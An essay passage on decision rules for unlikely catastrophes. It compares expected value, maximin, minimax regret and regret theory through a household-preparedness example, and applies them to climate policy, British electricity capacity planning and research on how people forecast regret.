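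One of the better tools Farber describes is *α-maxmin*, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case, α, reflects how pessimistic the decider wants to be. Suppose the household can say only that *p* is between 1% and 10%, and keeps the probability of the unpreventable catastrophe at 6%. Its expected loss is then between 6.5 and 11 if it does not prepare, and between 7.2 and 9 if it does. Preparing gives the lower weighted loss if α is more than about a quarter. The household still has to choose α, and the method includes no rule for choosing it. Farber regards this as an advantage for governments, because it leaves the judgement to elected or appointed officials instead of hiding it in technical analysis.

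He also describes Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, redesign it and repeat the process. The final plan does tolerably well in most futures but may not be the best for any of them.

Farber recounts that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle (roughly, that regulators should guard against serious harms without waiting for proof), has nonetheless proposed several versions of it for catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to consider very unlikely catastrophes. A stronger one adds a margin of safety, depending on its price, and the strongest tries to eliminate the worst case. More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad, for some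 catastrophic risks, with limits to keep it sensible.

The guardrails matter because maximin depends only on the worst outcome. It is most reasonable when avoiding that outcome costs little, and Farber calls it a blunt tool where precaution is expensive. The household's worst outcome is a loss of 100 if it doesn't prepare and 101 if it does. Under maximin it therefore shouldn't prepare, which is surprising for a supposedly cautious rule. Minimax regret, another rule that needs no probabilities, treats the case differently.

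Farber concedes that decision science has not settled on one method, but thinks imperfect tools are better than leaving catastrophe out of the analysis. That seems right for a regulator, who has to publish one anyway. A household will probably learn more by working out its threshold and asking whether it believes *p* is higher.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

As the harm averted grows, the threshold *C*/*H* shrinks towards zero. If a precaution costs 1 and would avert a harm of a billion, it is worth taking at any probability above one in a billion. So it seems that someone could justify almost any precaution by describing a terrible enough disaster, however far-fetched. Philosophers call this willingness to act on tiny chances of huge stakes *fanaticism*. Carlsmith accepts that it follows directly from maximising expected value if there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome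 can be. He considers this a red flag, which is one reason he is interested in theories that set a limit.

Regulators commonly deal with the problem by ignoring risks below some cutoff, calling them *de minimis*, or too small to matter. Stefánsson explains why this is hard to do consistently. A regulator who judges chemicals one by one may find each risk below the cutoff and approve them all, although together they pose a risk well above it. If the cutoff is 1 in 1,000 and each of fifty chemicals independently carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster, a regulator who approves them all accepts about a 2.5% chance of at least one disaster.

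It may be better to question the size of the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman assumed that there is no limit to how bad a catastrophe could be, but Stefánsson cites John Broome's reply that "We are a finite species living on a finite planet". A limit helps only if it is low enough. If we simply count lives, preventing eight billion deaths would still justify sacrificing one person to remove any extinction risk above 1 in 8 billion.

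A household deciding for itself can lose at most about 100, so even a perfect remedy that costs 1 isn't worth buying against a danger less likely than 1%. Fanaticism is mainly a problem for people who count all of humanity, or all future generations, in the loss.

### Precaution without a stopping point

A related worry is that those people will never be able to stop investigating. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, starts from the fact that every real decision involves some missing knowledge, and that people can usually spend more time and money on finding out. With ordinary risks, at some point deciding matters more than being surer. Rules for licensing drugs set such a point, and it does little harm if they set it somewhat arbitrarily. But an existential risk threatens to destroy everything of value, so no other concern seems important enough to justify stopping. Munthe compares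 each such risk to a black hole that could swallow every resource people have.

Munthe compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal salvation or damnation makes it prudent to be religious. He had asked in a blog post why people who worry about existential risk don't all go to mass, and Haggstrom gave three answers.

Haggstrom said that religions offer incompatible ways to escape damnation, so Pascal's wager doesn't favour any of them. Munthe replies that the world could also end in countless imaginable ways, which call for different precautions. Haggstrom also said that the religious claims are much less well supported than the existential risks. Munthe considers this another arbitrary cutoff, and an odd one for people who say that a vast danger deserves attention even when it is very uncertain. Haggstrom added that he and others were asking only for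 moderate efforts. Munthe asks what justifies the moderation if the stakes are as high as they say.

The second exchange is less one-sided than Munthe suggests. A person who weighs dangers by their probability doesn't need a cutoff to treat a well-supported danger as more pressing than a fanciful one. An expected-value calculation can also show where to stop spending, because each further unit usually averts less harm than the one before. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that halting AI is impossible and finds that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk, even on estimates from the very bottom of the expert range. Both sums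 are enormous but still limited. However, these results depend on having probabilities and a finite value for what is at stake, and Munthe's challenge is strongest when nobody can supply either.

Munthe proposes two limits of his own. The first is to find an option that is good enough. Suppose a society could use a new technology at once, never use it, or investigate it for a shorter or longer time before deciding. If one of the middle options is good enough, doing less is irresponsible, and doing more becomes much harder to justify. What counts as good enough can't depend on the stakes in the particular case, since an existential threat would then raise the standard until only total commitment met it. Munthe therefore wants an absolute standard, one that wouldn't require people to close public services or give up clean drinking water to pay for a possible escape to other stars in case a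 meteorite strikes. But he has not worked out what the standard should be.

The second limit is practical. Munthe believes that people are reluctant to begin a vast project with no clear end and, once they have begun, keep finding reasons to continue. Without limits, they may ignore existential risks or let lesser ones consume them. They should therefore decide in advance when a project will end and what would make them abandon it. These stopping points can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well.

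Munthe finds the second proposal slightly more promising, and it is easier to follow. Before buying anything, a household could set a budget and a date for reviewing it. However, Munthe cites no studies to support the psychology and relies on readers to recognise it from their own experience.

### Risk aversion and extinction

Expected value treats a gamble as worth its average outcome, but some philosophers think a rational person may be more cautious. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve, she is certain to see 49. At another, she has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first.

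Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* allows for this. It starts with the value of an option's worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A moderately cautious person might raise each of these probabilities to the power 1.5. A probability of 0.5 then becomes about 0.35, so Sheila's gamble is worth only about 35 species to her.

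For the household's first estimate, the same function gives a loss of about 11.7 without preparing and 11.0 with it, so caution strengthens the case for preparing. With the total risk fixed at 10%, caution lowers the reducible risk needed to justify preparing from 3.3% to about 2.3%. In the second estimate, the reducible risk is 2%, so the household should still not prepare.

Pettigrew argues that caution may count against preventing human extinction, because extinction is not the worst that could happen. His model compares doing nothing with giving to either of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund makes extinction slightly less likely, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity, makes it slightly more likely. In the model, if humanity survives, the future will probably be mediocre, but there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of extraordinary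 happiness and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery.

The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value, since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But the cautious weighting shrinks the weight of the happy future to about 1 in 32 million and raises that of the miserable one to about 1 in 7 million. Under these weights, survival looks like a bad gamble, and the Quiet End Foundation ranks first.

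Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may extend to donors who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, the leader of a roped party of eight climbers must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. He believes she should turn back, because someone who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are averse to risk, so a donor whose choice affects all of humanity should perhaps be cautious on their behalf.

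He finds that the result holds whatever the probability of extinction. At this level of caution, it fails if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable. It can also fail if both charities spend some of their money on improving the future, if there is one.

The weakest point is probably the 1 in 10 million chance assigned to the long miserable future. If that chance were 1 in 100 million, the same calculation would favour the Happy Future Fund, and nobody has evidence to show which figure is more accurate. Pettigrew doesn't claim to know what to conclude, and hopes that nobody will redirect their donations because of the paper. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, either about what makes a future good or about how much caution morality allows.

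## Deciding by regret

A household that decides by regret compares two possible mistakes instead of the two averages it would compare using expected value. It can turn its losses into regrets by subtracting the smaller loss in each column from both figures in that column.

| | No catastrophe | Reducible catastrophe | Unpreventable catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not prepare | 0 | 29 | 0 |
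| Prepare | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The most the household can regret is 1 if it prepares and 29 if it doesn't, so preparing looks like the obvious choice by this measure. But on the household's second estimate, which put the reducible risk at 2%, not preparing had the better expected value. Both methods start from the same losses, so their disagreement must come from something else.

### Average regret

Using regret does not by itself cause the difference. Suppose the household weights each regret by its probability and adds up the results. On its first estimate, with a reducible risk of 4%, the average regret is 0.96 for preparing and 1.16 for not preparing, so it should prepare. On its second estimate, the figures are 0.98 and 0.58, so it should not. These are the same decisions as before, with the same margins of 0.2 and 0.4.

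Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that the act with the smallest expected loss always has the smallest expected regret too. The smallest losses in the three columns are 0, 21 and 100, and their average, weighted by the probabilities in the first estimate, is 6.84. Turning losses into regrets subtracts 6.84 from the expected loss of each act, so 7.8 becomes 0.96 and 8.0 becomes 1.16. Subtracting the same amount from every expected loss can't change which is smallest, however many acts and states there are.

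Someone who multiplies each regret by its probability and picks the option with the lowest total will make the same choice as someone who maximizes expected value. To reach a different decision, the household has to ignore the probabilities or give large regrets disproportionate weight.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, a rule that ignores probabilities and selects the act whose largest regret across all states is smallest. The household's largest regret is 1 if it prepares and 29 if it doesn't, so under this rule it should prepare, whether the reducible risk is 4%, 2% or one in a million.

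The rule can also justify paying a high price. If the preparations cost *C*, the household's largest regret is *C* if it buys them and 30 − *C* if it doesn't, so under the rule it should buy them at any price below 15. If the risk is one in a million, maximizing expected value would justify paying no more than 0.00003.

Savage proposed his rule while reviewing a book by Abraham Wald, who had studied maximin. Dominitz and Manski (2025) recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that Savage criticised maximin as pessimistic because it considers only the worst states. The household's table supports his complaint. By following maximin and not preparing, the household would save 1 in a world that is lost anyway but give up the chance to save 29 in a world where preparing would help. Minimax regret avoids this because the 100 the household would lose either way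 cancels out.

Anderson and Zachary make the same case for public planners, who may face a scenario in which every option does badly. They argue that it would be foolish to let a tiny improvement in that scenario settle the whole plan. They also compared the two rules on problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Choosing by the worst cost alone gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. Minimax regret ignores the probabilities, but using them would have lowered the average only slightly further, to 0.325.

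That result is less encouraging for the household than it looks. Ignoring probabilities does little harm when the states are equally likely, but it does the most harm when their probabilities are very unequal, as they are by definition when a catastrophe is unlikely.

### Regret theory

The other step is to keep the probabilities but give large regrets extra weight. David Bell published a theory of this kind in 1982, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden independently published one the same year. They meant their *regret theory* mainly to explain how people choose. Bell suggested that people might accept less money on average to avoid discovering that another option would have been better.

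The theory compares two acts state by state. Let *d* be the extra loss from not preparing, which is −1 if there is no catastrophe, 29 in a reducible one and −1 in an unpreventable one. The household should prepare if

*p*₁*Q*(*d*₁) + *p*₂*Q*(*d*₂) + *p*₃*Q*(*d*₃) > 0,

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of the three states and *Q* is a function that gives each difference its weight in the decision. Larger differences get more weight, and a difference counts equally whichever act it favours, so *Q*(−*d*) = −*Q*(*d*). If *Q*(*d*) is simply *d*, the sum is the difference between the two expected losses and the theory agrees with expected value. It departs from expected value when *Q* grows faster than the difference itself.

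Suppose the household raises the size of each difference to the power 1.5. A difference of 1 still counts as 1, but a difference of 29 now counts as about 156. On the second estimate, the case for preparing is 0.02 × 156, or about 3.1, and the case against is 0.98 × 1, or 0.98, so the household should prepare, although expected value favours doing nothing. The reducible risk needed to justify preparing falls from 3.3% to about 0.64%.

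The power of 1.5 is only an illustration, and the answer is very sensitive to it:

| Power | Weight of a regret of 29 | Reducible risk needed to justify preparing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29 | 3.3% |
| 1.2 | 57 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 156 | 0.64% |
| 2 | 841 | 0.12% |

Under the second estimate, any power above about 1.16 reverses the advice. As the power rises further, the threshold falls towards zero and the household comes closer to following minimax regret.

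Some evidence suggests that people do weigh differences in this way. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No way of valuing the sums fits both choices. If winning nothing has a value of 0, the first choice implies that 11% of the value of $1 million is more than 10% of the value of $5 million, and the second implies that it is less.

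*Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, 2023) shows that regret theory can account for both choices. It does so only if one large difference impresses people more than the same difference split in two, as a power above 1 implies. The largest possible difference, between nothing and $5 million, arises only in the second pair of gambles, where one ticket may win nothing when the other would have won $5 million.

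However, when experimenters rewrite the gambles so that the 89% chance common to each pair is easy to see, more people choose as expected utility would predict. The rewriting doesn't change the regret calculation, so regret can't be the whole explanation. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under uncertainty, is a rival explanation that economists widely use. Evidence that people choose to avoid regret also doesn't show that they should, which depends on whether felt regret deserves weight of its own.

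### Leaving out probability

Like the argument from regret, minimax regret takes no account of how likely each mistake is. Its defenders reply that often nobody knows how likely each mistake is. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that policy analysts routinely claim more certainty than their evidence supports. Several theories may fit the same data, and he wants governments to be able to choose a policy without first pretending to know which theory is true.

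Missing data provide a simple example. Suppose 70% of the people in a survey answer, and 60% of those who answer say yes. If nothing is known about the rest, the true share of yes could be anywhere from 42% to 72%, and a bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow that range. An analyst who assumes that the people who did not answer resemble those who did will report 60%. One who uses minimax regret, with squared error as the loss, will report 57%, the middle of the range, because it cannot be more than 15 percentage points from the true share.

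Dominitz and Manski study this kind of problem. They ask whether artificial intelligence will handle gaps in evidence better than people do. Despite its title, their paper is not about how to prepare for the dangers of AI. They see no sign that systems built on today's machine learning are on course to handle such gaps better. They consider expected value, maximin and minimax regret all reasonable ways to decide, and think intelligence lies mainly in drawing up a realistic list of states. A list can be too short if the decider is surer than the evidence allows, or too long if the decider ignores what people do know.

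The choice under minimax regret depends heavily on which states are listed. Suppose the household's preparations include fuel for a generator, and the list is extended to include a state in which the fuel catches fire. In that state, an unprepared household loses nothing and a prepared one loses 41, including the usual cost of 1. The regret of having prepared is therefore 41, which exceeds the regret of 29 for not preparing, so the rule now favours not preparing. If the chance of such a fire is 1 in 10,000, it adds only about 0.004 to the expected cost of preparing, but minimax regret does not take probabilities into account.

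A sensible household would leave the fire off the list because it is so unlikely, but that is a judgement about probability, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The household could just as well have left off the reducible catastrophe. Preparing would then have been worse in every remaining state, and no reasonable rule would have recommended it. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who adopt a minimax rule often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a very few scenarios.

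They suggest a compromise for planners who know something about the probabilities but can't give exact figures. A planner might say only that an extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it is based on, or that some scenario has at least a certain probability. The planner then calculates the average regret of each option under every set of probabilities that fits these limits, and picks the option whose highest average regret is lowest.

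For example, suppose the household is confident only that the reducible risk is between 1% and 10%. Its average regret could be as high as 0.99 if it prepares and 2.9 if it doesn't, so it should prepare. This seems a better way to allow for uncertainty about probabilities than ignoring them, because even a rough range can rule out the one-in-a-million cases in which minimax regret gives its least plausible advice.

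### Options that nobody takes

The choice can also depend on options that the household turns down. Suppose the household is offered an even-money bet of 30 that there will be no catastrophe, and the stake would use up its money for supplies. If it takes the bet, it gains 30 if nothing happens and loses another 30 in a reducible catastrophe. In an unpreventable catastrophe, the bet goes unsettled because nobody survives.

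| | No catastrophe | Reducible | Unpreventable | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not prepare | 0 | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| Prepare | 1 | 21 | 101 | 31 |
| Take the bet | −30 | 80 | 100 | 59 |

Minimax regret favoured preparing before the bet was offered, but now it favours not preparing, and the bet ranks last. The household therefore rejects the bet but also abandons its preparations, only because the bet was available.

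People who pass up a winning bet do have something to regret, and a defender might say that this makes the result natural. But the household passes up the bet whether it prepares or not, so the missed 30 gives it no reason to favour either act. The 30 matters only because it raises both regrets in the first column, which makes the choice depend on the trivial 1 spent on supplies instead of the 29 they would save.

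This can't happen with expected value. On the first estimate, the bet would be the best choice, with an average gain of 17.8. But the expected losses of the other two acts would stay at 7.8 and 8.0, so a household that disliked gambling would still prepare.

Anderson and Zachary prove that whenever an option is better than all the others in even one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding another option with suitably chosen costs. This worries them because firms that want public contracts often supply the options. A firm could submit a proposal it expects to be rejected in order to change which of the others wins.

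One possible remedy is to compare each option with the median option in a given state instead of the best one, so that an extreme proposal has less influence. That may make the process harder to manipulate, but it doesn't solve the household's problem. With only two acts, the median is halfway between them and the household should prepare, but adding the bet still changes that advice.

They also prove a stronger result about rules that score each option by combining its regrets. If there are at least three options, and the score never falls when a regret rises and never jumps, the only such rules that ignore irrelevant options are those that amount to minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. A planner who wants regret to affect the choice must therefore accept that rejected options will sometimes affect it too.

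Some theorists do accept it. The economist Jörg Stoye has shown that minimax regret follows from eight principles, two of which are weaker versions of the requirement that irrelevant options not matter. So the rule isn't arbitrary, but the principles won't persuade anyone who thinks the household should have kept its supplies.

The way planners group their decisions can also change the result. In an example from Anderson and Zachary, each of two identical projects brings a regret of 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead and a regret of 4 in another if it doesn't. If planners consider each project separately, both should go ahead, because 3 is the smaller regret. If they consider the projects together, doing both risks a regret of 6, doing neither risks 8, and doing just one risks only 4. A household that considered a water filter on Monday and a generator on Tuesday might therefore buy both,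 while one that considered them together would buy one. Buying only one as a hedge may be sensible, but that choice shouldn't depend on whether the household considers the two purchases together.

Another example weakens an argument for expected value. Carlsmith's walker had only two options and so could not avoid acting on some probability of deer, but someone with three options can make a choice that fits no set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise option with losses of 4, 3 and 3 in three scenarios. One rival option has losses of 0, 5 and 2, and the other has losses of 5, 0 and 0. Minimax regret selects the compromise because its largest regret is 4, while each rival's is 5. Yet no set of probabilities would give the compromise the lowest average loss. Anyone who believes that every sound choice must fit some set of probabilities will count this against the rule,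 but someone who thinks the probabilities are truly unknown may see the rule as a reasonable way of never being badly wrong.

### Preferences that go in circles

Regret theory compares options two at a time, so a third option can't change the result of a comparison. Problems arise when someone combines the comparisons. Suppose the household can afford one of three emergency kits and expects exactly one of three equally likely disasters. The table shows the household's losses.

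| | Blackout | Epidemic | Flood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kit A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Kit B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Kit C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Each kit has an expected loss of 10, so they are equal in expected value. But when differences are raised to the power of 1.5, one difference of 20 counts for about 89, while two differences of 10 together count for about 63. Kit B does better than kit A by 20 in a flood and worse by 10 in each of the other two disasters, so the household prefers B to A. For the same reason, it prefers C to B and A to C.

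These preferences form a circle, which somebody could exploit. A household that owned kit A would pay a little to exchange it for B, a little more to exchange B for C, and a little more again to get A back. It would end up with the same kit and less money. Minimax regret can also produce circles when people use it to compare options in pairs, as Anderson and Zachary show with an example.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan prove that if *Q* has a particular exponential form, regret theory never produces a circle among independent gambles, such as tickets in separate lotteries, and can still explain Allais's puzzle. Their proof doesn't cover the kit example, because the results of all three kits depend on the *same* disaster, as do the results of the acts in nearly every decision about preparing. In the kit example, a circle appears whenever a difference of 20 counts for more than twice as much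 as a difference of 10, and this is true of their exponential form too.

A defender of regret theory could deny that the circular preferences are irrational. Owning kit B after turning down A is a different experience from owning B after turning down C, so perhaps the household isn't ranking the same things each time. This may well be right as psychology, but it is less helpful as advice. A household offered all three kits still has to choose one, and the pairwise comparisons give it a reason to reject each.

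### Cutting carbon dioxide emissions

These rules suit climate policy because experts disagree about the models as well as the numbers to put into them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) combines five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two models of the cost of cutting emissions and five models of the damage from warming into 100 models of the future.

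For each of 100 climate models, one study worked out the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were true. It then tested every path in every model, which gave 10,000 regrets. The path whose largest regret was smallest eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the candidate paths take longer, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the paths, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

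The cuts are this rapid because emitting too much causes much more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less. For the largest regrets, the ratio is about fifteen. These come mostly from models in which warming keeps slowing economic growth, so the losses accumulate.

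For comparison, Rennels and colleagues gave all 100 models equal probability and calculated the path with the highest expected welfare. That path reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the one chosen to avoid regret. They conclude that avoiding regret, rather than maximising expected welfare, supports faster cuts.

Some of the researchers' evidence makes this hard to accept as it stands. They also picked the path with the lowest *average* regret, again weighting the models equally, and it too reaches zero in 2050. But minimising average regret is the same as maximising expected welfare, so this path should match the welfare-maximising one, which reaches zero thirty years later. The most likely explanation is that the two searches covered different options. The researchers chose the path with the lowest average regret from their 100 candidates, but they calculated the welfare-maximising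 path separately and never added it to the candidates. If so, much of the thirty-year gap comes from the difference in options, not from aversion to regret. When both regret rules choose from the same 100 paths, the results are nearly identical until 2050 and differ mainly in how soon the world begins to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits.

The list of states matters here as well. The study includes five models of climate damage but only two of the cost of cutting emissions, both from the same family. The researchers could find few others that fitted their framework, and they acknowledge this as a significant limitation. A model in which rapid cuts were ruinously expensive would have increased the regret of cutting too fast, and might have led to a slower path. The study's policies also stay fixed as people learn more, whereas real ones could change. The damage models alone may still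 be a good reason for rapid cuts, but the date of 2050 depends on which models were available.

### British electricity planning

British planners use minimax regret, which they call *least worst regret*, to help decide how many power stations to pay for. The electricity system operator recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure for a winter several years ahead, when nobody knows how cold it will be or how much power people will use.

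Too little capacity leaves some customers without electricity, a loss the planners value at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. Too much capacity wastes £49,000 a year for each extra megawatt. An extra megawatt is worth buying if, without it, the expected shortage would exceed 2.88 hours a year (49,000 divided by 17,000). This is the household's threshold with hours of shortage in place of the probability of disaster, and it is close to the official reliability standard of three hours. But the expected hours of shortage depend on the scenario, and the planners use least worst regret so that they don't have to say how likely each scenario is.

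*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) examines the operator's 2015 recommendation for the winter of 2019–20, which considered 19 scenarios. Zachary showed that only two of them determined the result, one with low demand and the other with high demand in a cold winter. The other 17 could have changed without affecting the result, as long as they did not become more extreme than those two. He proved that this happens whenever planners choose a single quantity and the cost curves have the usual bowl shape.

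The two decisive scenarios were variations that the operator had added to test its results, and were not among its five main scenarios. Anyone checking the recommendation would therefore have had to look hardest at scenarios that seemed relatively minor. Zachary concludes only that planners need to take great care over the extremes, not that they should abandon the rule.

In this case the method made little practical difference. Zachary calculated that least worst regret gave 47.8 gigawatts. Assigning equal probability to the five main scenarios gave 47.7, and assigning it to all 19 gave 48.0. When he left out a scenario supplied by the government, the probability-based answers rose slightly, to 48.0 and 48.1, while the regret-based answer stayed the same. The results were so close because the scenarios were fairly evenly spread between the extremes and their regret curves had similar shapes.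 An unlikely catastrophe has neither feature, so the household can learn little from this result.

The rule is still the usual method of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), according to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), an independent review for the government. But NESO no longer relies on it alone. For the winter of 2027–28, it recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts in the auction held a year ahead, including a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts on top of the least worst regret result. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) had described the first such premium, a year earlier, as something of a departure from precedent.

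NESO's reason for adding the premium supports Zachary's warning. NESO now handles more of the uncertainty through simulations that include probabilities, which leaves fewer separate scenarios for the regret calculation. With fewer scenarios, the rule no longer produced the level of safety that ministers had accepted in the past, so NESO added capacity to restore it. The planners already had a view about how much risk was acceptable, and they corrected the rule when it provided less safety than they wanted.

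The Panel of Technical Experts supported the premium but called it ad hoc. It also noted that the system operator, NESO, has a reason to be cautious, because it would take some of the blame for a blackout but pay none of the cost of excess capacity. The panel had no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited this position. It asked NESO and the government to work towards a fully probabilistic method, with formal rules for how much extra safety to buy. The energy ministry, DESNZ (2026), took the panel's advice into account when it set the terms for the auctions planned for March 2027.

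## Deciding whether expected regret should count

Britain's electricity planners calculate regret as the difference between two costs, but people who invoke regret when deciding whether to store food or flee a fire usually mean the feeling. They expect to be sorry later and think this should influence what they do now.

Expected regret could count in three ways. Regret is painful, so it may be a *harm* to add to the other losses. People know more when they look back, so their later regret may be *evidence* about which choice is better. Or a household might imagine looking back as a *test* of whether it could defend its choice whatever happened. One of these reasons can apply without the others. Someone who expects to feel a regret that they consider silly has a harm to avoid, but has learned nothing about which choice is better.

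### How much would the regret cost?

On the household's second estimate, which puts the reducible catastrophe at 2%, not preparing is better by 0.4. That comparison counts harms such as hunger and cold but not how the household would feel about its choice. Suppose that being caught unprepared would also bring felt regret equivalent to a loss of *R*. At a 2% chance, this adds 0.02*R* to the expected loss of not preparing, so preparing is better once *R* exceeds 20. The supplies would have prevented a harm of 30, so regret would change the decision only if the household minded its mistake more than two-thirds as much as that harm.

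*R* has to be a harm separate from the losses already in the sum. The measured regret of 29 is a difference between those losses, so adding it would count the hunger twice.

The household may also regret buying supplies that it never needs. This regret would be much milder, but it could arise in the 90 cases out of 100 in which no catastrophe comes. If it were set at 0.1, *R* would have to exceed about 25 to justify preparing, and if it were set at 0.5, about 43. On the first estimate, where preparing was better by 0.2, counting both kinds of regret can reverse the advice. For example, if being caught unprepared brought a regret of 5 and wasted supplies brought one of 0.45, the household would do very slightly better not to prepare.

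*R* could easily exceed 20 in a worse catastrophe, where a child might die for want of medicine, but the harm itself would then be far greater than 30. If regret always equalled the harm that preparing would have averted, counting it would double the benefit of preparing and halve the threshold, from 3.3% to 1.7%. Minimax regret goes much further and favours preparing even at one in a million. For expected regret to justify preparing at that probability, *R* would have to be about a million.

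The philosopher Mark Schroeder makes a similar calculation about money in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper* (2018). Aditya can have $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $10 million. If the extra $9 million is worth only as much to him as the first million, the gamble is worth 1.8 times as much as the certain $1 million, before counting regret. He will regret gambling if he gets nothing, but there is only a 10% chance of that. For regret to justify taking the certain $1 million, it would have to be more than eight times as bad as the $1 million is good. An unrelated gift of $10 million a week later would make up for only a quarter of regret that bad.

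Schroeder agrees that people who care about regret should count it, but he finds giving it this much weight absurd. By a 2018 estimate, donating the million to a malaria charity would save about 352 lives. If the extra $9 million were worth only a fifth as much as the first million, the regret would have to be 0.8 times as bad as the million is good. Regret is therefore more likely to settle a close decision.

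Howard, in *Transformative Choices and the Specter of Regret*, also gives the pain of regret a small role, mainly as a tie-breaker, even when the regret is unwarranted. If the pain were all that mattered, a patient who feared regretting an operation could do just as well by planning to take antidepressants or see a therapist afterwards. But most people who fear regret want to avoid the bad choice itself, which treatment afterwards wouldn't prevent. Howard thinks a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child makes no mistake by ignoring the pain of future regret altogether. A household choosing for its children is in a similar position, because the children's hunger matters more than how their parents would feel about having caused it.

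### Forecasting the feeling

A household that wants to include *R* has to forecast it, and people aren't especially good at predicting regret. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared predicted regret with actual regret in four studies. In one, students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after nearly winning a contest than after clearly losing it. In the others, subway riders made the same mistake about missing a train narrowly rather than by a wide margin. Riders who missed a train narrowly felt no more regret than those who missed it by a wide margin. The suggested explanation is that people are very good at avoiding self-blame and don't realise how good they are.

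A near miss in preparing might be putting supplies in an online basket but never paying for them. Going by these results, a household that did this would probably overestimate how much worse it would feel for having come so close.

People sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how much regret they will feel. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* reports that people who made fairly high offers in a negotiation, and unexpectedly failed, felt less regret than they had predicted. But students who received higher marks than they expected had slightly underestimated their regret and overestimated how much they would rejoice. The paper advises discounting both feelings when making a decision.

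Nobody in these studies lost a home or a spouse. Someone who misses a train can blame the ticket machine and catch the next train, but Jo Ann Knobloch, widowed by Hurricane Ian, could not undo her loss. However, self-blame might be easier to avoid after a catastrophe for which the whole country was unprepared. The studies are a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of *R*, but they don't provide a better forecast.

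### Doing something and doing nothing

The household's more harmful mistake would be failing to prepare, so it matters whether people regret omissions more than actions. For a long time, the evidence suggested that people regret omissions less. In a scenario by Kahneman and Tversky, Mr Paul considers switching to another company's shares and decides against it, while Mr George does switch. Each then learns that he would have been $1,200 better off had he chosen differently. When asked who feels more regret, 92% of people said George.

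Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret*, suspected that the pattern of regret changes with time. They telephoned 60 adults in Syracuse, New York, and asked whether, looking back on their lives, they more regretted things they had done or things they had not done. Three-quarters chose things they had not done. Because people might have more omissions to regret, the researchers asked another 30 adults, in Chicago, to compare their single biggest regret of each kind, and 70% chose the omission. They also collected 213 regrets from 77 people, including retired professors, nursing-home residents and students. Of the regrets that could be classified as actions or failures to act, 63% were failures to act.

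In the study people usually cite, Gilovich and Medvec asked 32 adults at bus stops and laundry rooms in Ithaca, New York, to think of their most regrettable action and inaction, once for the past week and once for their whole lives. For the past week, 53% regretted the action more, but for their whole lives, 84% regretted the inaction more.

That is a large reversal from a very small sample, and later studies have found a weaker one. In 2022, Yeung and Feldman repeated four of the original studies online with 988 Americans, according to Silicon Canals. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* reports that three of them showed the pattern, with weaker effects, but the bus-stop study did not.

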